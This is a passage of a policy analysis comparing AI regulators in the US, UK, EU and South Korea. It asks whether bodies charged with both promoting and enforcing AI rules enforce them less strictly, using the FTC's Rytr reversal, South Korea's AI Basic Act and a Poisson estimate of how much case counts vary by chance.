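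The centre continued to test models. In autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less secure and less capable than leading American ones. This is some evidence that a remit to promote AI affects which companies a regulator criticises in public. But the change of administration would probably have shifted the centre's attention to Chinese models even without a new name, and those models had become much more important since 2024.

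As of October 2026, the main federal guidance on AI risk was still voluntary. The Trump administration ordered a revision to remove the guidance's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Two Democratic senators have proposed an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce that could seek penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Their bill would put enforcement in the department that already runs the centre.

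The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take enforcement action against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. It has up to five commissioners, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners. That September the Supreme Court let the dismissal of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, stand while it considered her case. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, planned to cut its staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100.

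In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for a review of the FTC's earlier investigations and orders. The plan also called for the FTC to seek to change or cancel any order that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce detailed product reviews from very little information. The order had banned Rytr from offering any service that generated reviews.

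The Rytr case is the clearest before-and-after comparison in the four countries because the FTC reviewed the same company's conduct twice under the same statute. It announced the case in September 2024 with four others about deceptive AI claims. The commissioners approved those four unanimously but split three to two on Rytr, with Ferguson among the dissenters. He objected to holding a company responsible for making a tool that some customers might use to deceive people. Fifteen months later, after the Democratic commissioners had left, the FTC adopted his view.

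The votes suggest that new leaders mattered more than the instruction to protect innovation. Ferguson had reached his view on Rytr ten months before the Action Plan. The plan may have prompted the FTC to reopen the case, but the 2024 majority would probably not have voted to cancel its own order.

The FTC continued to enforce the law against AI companies. In February 2025, under Ferguson, it completed its order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". It later acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about companion chatbots. Its leaders became more lenient on one theory of liability but continued to pursue open deception, so a count of AI cases would not show the change.

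### South Korea's science ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, makes the Ministry of Science and ICT responsible for both promoting and policing AI. The law's aims include protecting people's rights and strengthening national competitiveness. The ministry must prepare a national plan for developing AI every three years. It can also investigate companies, order them to correct breaches and fine them up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The duties it enforces include telling people when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, labelling AI-generated content and managing the risks of the most powerful models.

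The president appoints the science minister and can dismiss him, so the ministry enforcing the rules is not independent of the government. Bae Kyung-hoon, who became minister in July 2025, previously ran LG's AI research institute. A month after he took office, the ministry chose five groups to develop national AI models with public support, including LG's institute, SK Telecom and Naver's cloud business. The ministry will therefore supervise companies it has supported, and a major enforcement case over safety against one of them could damage the reputation of its own programme.

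The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. In the meantime, it planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious rights violations, and it opened a help desk for companies. The first fines therefore cannot come before late January 2027. Because the delay is announced policy, a lack of fines in 2026 would not show how willing the ministry's officials are to punish companies.

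The grace period could come from a wish to protect the industry, as critics of promotional mandates would expect. But many regulators phase in new laws, and the EU also gave model developers a year without fines. The need for time to prepare is a weaker explanation for the low maximum fine, which lawmakers set before Bae became minister.

South Korea's privacy authority acted against DeepSeek within weeks, and in August 2025 it fined SK Telecom about 135 billion won over a data breach. That is about 4,500 times the highest fine under the AI Basic Act. The comparison shows how much the two laws differ, but not whether the science ministry would be less willing than the privacy authority to use stronger powers.

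### What the comparisons can show

The table sets out what politicians changed and what else happened at about the same time.

| Body | Change in mission or leadership | Enforcement before | Enforcement after | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Enforcement powers added to existing duties, August 2026 | Informal supervision | Formal requests to more than 30 companies | Major incidents, more staff |
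| UK Competition and Markets Authority | New chair and growth steer, 2025 | Four AI partnerships reviewed, none blocked | One AI partnership reviewed, not blocked; Google designated in search | New powers over digital markets, planned staff cuts |
| UK Information Commissioner | Duty to consider innovation, August 2025 | Few fines, preference for persuasion | £14m fine for Capita; Grok investigation | New board structure |
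| US AI Safety Institute | New name and remit, June 2025 | Voluntary tests | Voluntary tests and criticism of DeepSeek | New president |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Two commissioners dismissed, review of AI orders, 2025 | Five AI cases announced in September 2024 | One order set aside; other deception cases continued | New president, planned staff cuts |
| South Korea's science ministry | Enforcement added to promotion, January 2026 | No AI law to enforce | Grace period on fines | New law |

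In every row, something besides the mission changed. Elections brought the new American leaders and the British growth policy, and each election could have affected enforcement without any change of mandate. The EU and South Korean regulators have no earlier period to compare, because neither could impose fines under the EU's AI Act or South Korea's AI Basic Act until 2026 at the earliest. Many cases that regulators finish after a reform also began before it, so the first year's results mostly reflect older decisions.

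Small numbers add to the problem. Suppose an agency brings five AI cases a year on average, and one case does not make another more likely. By the Poisson formula, the standard model for counting such events, the chance that it brings three or fewer in a given year is:

e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 5²/2 + 5³/6) ≈ 0.265

A drop from five cases to three would happen in about one year in four even if officials had not changed. A year with no cases would have a probability of only about 0.7%, so it would be much stronger evidence of a change. Real cases often come in groups, as the FTC's did in September 2024, which makes chance swings larger.

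Britain's growth duty allows a better research design because it took effect for different regulators at different times. Researchers could compare Ofcom and the energy and water regulators before and after 2024 with regulators that had held the duty since 2017. Other events could still distort this comparison. In May 2025, a year after it received the duty, the water regulator Ofwat imposed its largest fine ever, about £123 million, on Thames Water. Ofcom began to enforce the Online Safety Act in the same period. Public anger about sewage and the new law are far more likely causes of this enforcement than the growth duty, but a simple before-and-after count might suggest that the duty makes regulators stricter.

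Over such short periods, regulators' stated reasons and votes are more useful evidence than case counts. The Rytr case is informative because commissioners explained their views and recorded their votes both times. The AI Office could provide similar evidence if it published its reasons for closing cases, particularly when it accepts a company's promise.

### Whether one body should promote and police AI

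Supporters of a combined role can argue that a body that works with developers learns more about their models. The US institute got access to unreleased models without the power to demand it, and companies might have been less open with an agency that could fine them. AI experts are also scarce, as the German government argued when it rejected a role for its data protection authorities. A ministry that funds model development should be better able to judge a developer's claim that a safeguard is impossible or too expensive, which would narrow the knowledge gap that Laffont and Tirole regard as a source of industry influence.

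Promoting AI and enforcing the rules on it may also support each other. Virkkunen argued in September that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. By that reasoning, officials who want the industry to grow have a reason to act on breaches that customers can see or hear about. They have much less reason to act on a hidden risk that has not yet harmed anyone, since the company and its regulator both avoid bad publicity if it stays hidden.

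The AI Office's experience suggests that regulators get limited access when they rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion but filed no report on RubyGems, and the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered did not satisfy the office. The office got further with its formal powers than with cooperation alone. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of the most powerful models, which suggests that the office wants to examine them more closely than company documents allow.

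Opponents of combined roles worry most about decisions that put the regulator's own projects at risk. South Korea's ministry might have to penalize a company it chose to support, and the Commission might have to restrict a European model while spending public money to help European AI catch up with American and Chinese rivals. Officials in that position might be lenient without being lobbied. Even if they weren't, the public would have trouble telling whether a decision was based on the law or on industrial policy.

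The American nuclear, aviation and offshore drilling reforms show that removing a regulator's duty to promote its industry may change little on its own. A new, separate AI enforcement agency would also need its own experts and political support, and could lose time hiring staff. A government that wanted quick results might do better to keep the existing staff in one agency but separate the decisions, so that the officials who investigate a company have no part in funding it and a different person decides whether to close the case.

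Outside review would help more if reviewers could act when the regulator does nothing. In Europe, an independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and national authorities can ask it to open a case, but neither can overrule the office if it refuses. The European Data Protection Board could force Ireland's data protection regulator to raise its fines, but no equivalent body can force the AI Office to impose one.
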